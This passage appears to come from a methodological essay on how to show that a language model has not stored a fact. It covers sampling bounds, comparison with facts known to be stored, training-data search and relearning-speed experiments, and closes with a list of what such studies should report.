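p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 samples, the upper limit is 0.3%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug trials where no patient has had a particular side effect. Such a trial sets an upper limit on the risk but does not show that the drug never causes the effect.

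The 0.3% limit applies only to one wording, one set of instructions and one sampling temperature. It does not limit the chance of a correct answer to a different question, or what the model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe can give the top rank to an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

The bound can fail for individual facts when an experimenter tests many of them. An answer with a 0.3% chance per sample has a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, so among 10,000 such answers, about 500 would never appear.

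*Missing data as data* observes that when a city's residents report no burglaries, this is better evidence that there were none if 99% of them answered than if only 10% did. Asking a language model one question a thousand times tests that question thoroughly, but it doesn't test other ways of asking it.

Repeated answers can also help estimate how much a model has yet to produce. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a method based on Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of items that appear only once or twice to estimate how many have not appeared. In the simplest version, if a model lists 1,000 theorems, counting repeats, and 50 of them occur only once, about 5% of its next answers should be new. The estimate covers only what the same kind of sampling would find. A theorem that the prompt can never elicit does not affect the counts, so the estimate can't show that the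 model lacks it.

### Comparison with facts known to be stored

The most direct way to strengthen a claim of absence is to run the whole set of extraction methods on comparable facts that the model has stored. Let S be the share of these that at least one method recovers, and G the share of absent facts on which at least one method gives a false success. After every method has failed on a fact, the odds that the model knows it are:

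odds(known | all fail) = κ/(1 − κ) × (1 − S)/(1 − G)

If κ is 70% and G is 5%, S has to be about 98% for a failed extraction to bring the chance that the model knows the fact below 5%. Showing that S is this high takes many comparison facts. By the rule of three, the methods would have to recover all of 150 stored facts to put an upper limit of 2% on the share they miss. If they missed one, the experimenter would need almost 240 facts for the same limit.

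Those facts should match the disputed one in relation, popularity, answer length and, where possible, the number and variety of its appearances in training. Invented facts make this control possible, but only if the model still stores them when it is tested. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. After training on the last fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier ones when training had simply repeated each statement in two formats, compared with 46% when it had used 24 varied examples per fact.

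Researchers looked for traces of the facts that the model seemed to have forgotten by measuring the probability of a standard sentence stating each one. In 54 combinations of fact and training run, the model failed every question, but the sentence's log probability had kept a median of 69% of the increase that training had produced. In these cases, the questions did not detect whatever remained.

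That remainder may be less than a complete fact. Training on strange statements could make similar statements more probable, so a fair comparison also needs invented sentences that were not in the model's training. Because the researchers added these facts after the model's main training, a method could recover all of them and still miss rare facts learned during it.

### Failure across unlike methods

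Failures to extract a fact are stronger evidence that it is absent when the methods work in different ways. For example, a researcher can ask the model an open question, have it complete the source passage, have it choose among candidate answers, and try to read the fact from its middle layers. Different readouts from the same model often recover different facts, so a second readout can find what the first missed.

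But even very different methods can share a weakness. Kendall and colleagues report that a blood test for inflammation detected 91% of tuberculosis patients with many bacteria in their sputum and 47% of those with few. Computer analysis of chest x-rays detected 96% and 82% of these groups. Neither method measures bacteria, but both did worse on the cases that a sputum test is also likely to miss. Rare facts may be like these cases, since prompts and linear readouts both tend to do worse on them.

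An experimenter should run the methods together on facts the model stores and measure how often at least one method finds the fact, instead of multiplying the methods' separate miss rates. The experimenter should also run the same combination on false facts.

### The training text and its cutoff date

If no training document states or implies a fact, the model could not have learned it from that text. The fact's absence from the training data is much stronger evidence that the model lacks it than a failure to answer a question, but researchers can check for it only in models with searchable training data, such as OLMo. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds exact matches between a model's output and trillions of tokens of training text. The tool can find the source of a sentence saying that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, but it might miss a document that gives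 the same fact in other words.

Searching for names has a similar weakness, because it misses indirect mentions. Gottesman and colleagues indexed their 3.6 billion training tokens, and the step that resolves such mentions contributed to 310 million of the 400 million entries. A name search would find some of those 310 million but would probably miss a great many. A complete search also has to cover other languages and every later stage of training.

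A model can also infer a fact that no document states. In the invented biographies, a model that knows a person's employer could work out the city where they work from the location of the company's headquarters. If no biography stated the city, a search for the person and the city would find nothing, yet the model could answer correctly. Whether this counts as knowledge depends on the definition, but the empty search does not show that the model must fail.

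A model may have learned a fact in one stage of training even if another stage omitted it. The Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms, gives each term an identifier, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama-3.1-8B the identifiers of 400 terms and withheld those of another 400. The model initially gave the wrong identifier for 379 of the withheld terms. At some point during the 20 passes through the training data, it gave the right one for 22 of these (5.8%), although this training never included them. The model seems unlikely to have inferred them, because the identifiers are largely arbitrary. These corrections were also more common for terms that the model had sometimes got right before, which suggests that it had already stored at least some of the answers.

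Events after the training cutoff are more useful for estimating false successes than for proving that a model lacks an older fact. Even as a control they are imperfect, because a model may correctly guess the result of a football match, and some facts about future events are public years ahead, such as the host city of the next Olympics. The official cutoff can also be wrong if the developer later trained the model on newer text.

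### Learning speed

A stored fact that a model cannot produce may still be quicker to teach than a new one. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones during further training.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured how quickly a language model learned the identifiers of 800 medical terms. Before training the model, they asked it about each term 50 times and checked whether any answer was correct. They then compared learning speeds for the terms that the model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. Terms with at least one correct answer among the 50 took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn, and the others took 11.4. A term's popularity in the medical literature also affected learning speed, but the difference remained after they adjusted for popularity.

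Slow learning in the second group does not prove that the facts were absent. By the rule of three, the success rate per sample could still be as high as about 6% after 50 failures. Some facts may also be slow to learn because their identifiers are unfamiliar or hard to reproduce.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) controlled for familiarity by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B three kinds of training on invented facts. In one, the model learned the correct answer. In another, it saw the same names and answers but never the link between them. In the third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained the model on about 3,000 other facts until it had partly forgotten the original ones, and then taught it the correct answers one at a time.

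The model relearned facts it had once known slightly faster than it learned facts whose link it had never seen. Learning a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so practice with the question does not seem to explain the result. Teaching a completely new fact took nearly four updates, and earlier learning reduced that by about 0.7 of an update, or 18%.

An average saving of less than one update cannot show whether a model has stored a particular fact. The forgetting was also only partial, so the model still favoured the answers it had previously learned when relearning began. The saving remained after Zhou adjusted for this, but the experiment covers only one small model and does not show where or how that model stored the facts.

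Using learning speed to prove absence is harder than using it to detect storage. The experimenter has to show that a fact is no easier to learn than a new one, and failing to find a difference is not enough. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if the distance between their answer distributions was below 0.03. But random variation in training made even models with the same history differ by about 0.04, so they would have failed the test. A study that claims equal learning speeds needs to measure this variation before choosing an equivalence margin. Measuring learning speed also teaches the model the fact, so the experimenter has to keep an untouched copy for later experiments.

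### What a study should report

Readers can judge a claim of absence only if they can see what the extraction methods might have missed. A study should report:

- every prompt it tried, including the ones it discarded, with the languages, solved examples, sampling settings and number of attempts;
- the tokens and layers it read from, the type of readout and how it chose among them, or a statement that it used only the model's output;
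- the scoring rule, with any threshold, candidate list, accepted names and instructions to a judge, and separate counts for refusals and unreadable replies;
- the success rates of the same complete procedure on false or absent facts, and those of a baseline that always gives the most common answer;
- the sensitivity of the complete procedure on stored facts, separately for each relation and level of popularity, with the number of facts in each group and the evidence that the model had stored them.

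Medical reporting guidelines already encourage researchers to show how a test's accuracy varies between groups of patients, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. For language models, small groups will often make these figures imprecise. If a method recovers 15 of 20 stored facts about rare people's employers, its sensitivity could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. The cost of testing more facts is modest. Calderon and colleagues estimate that running all ten WikiProfile tasks on a leading model costs roughly $500.
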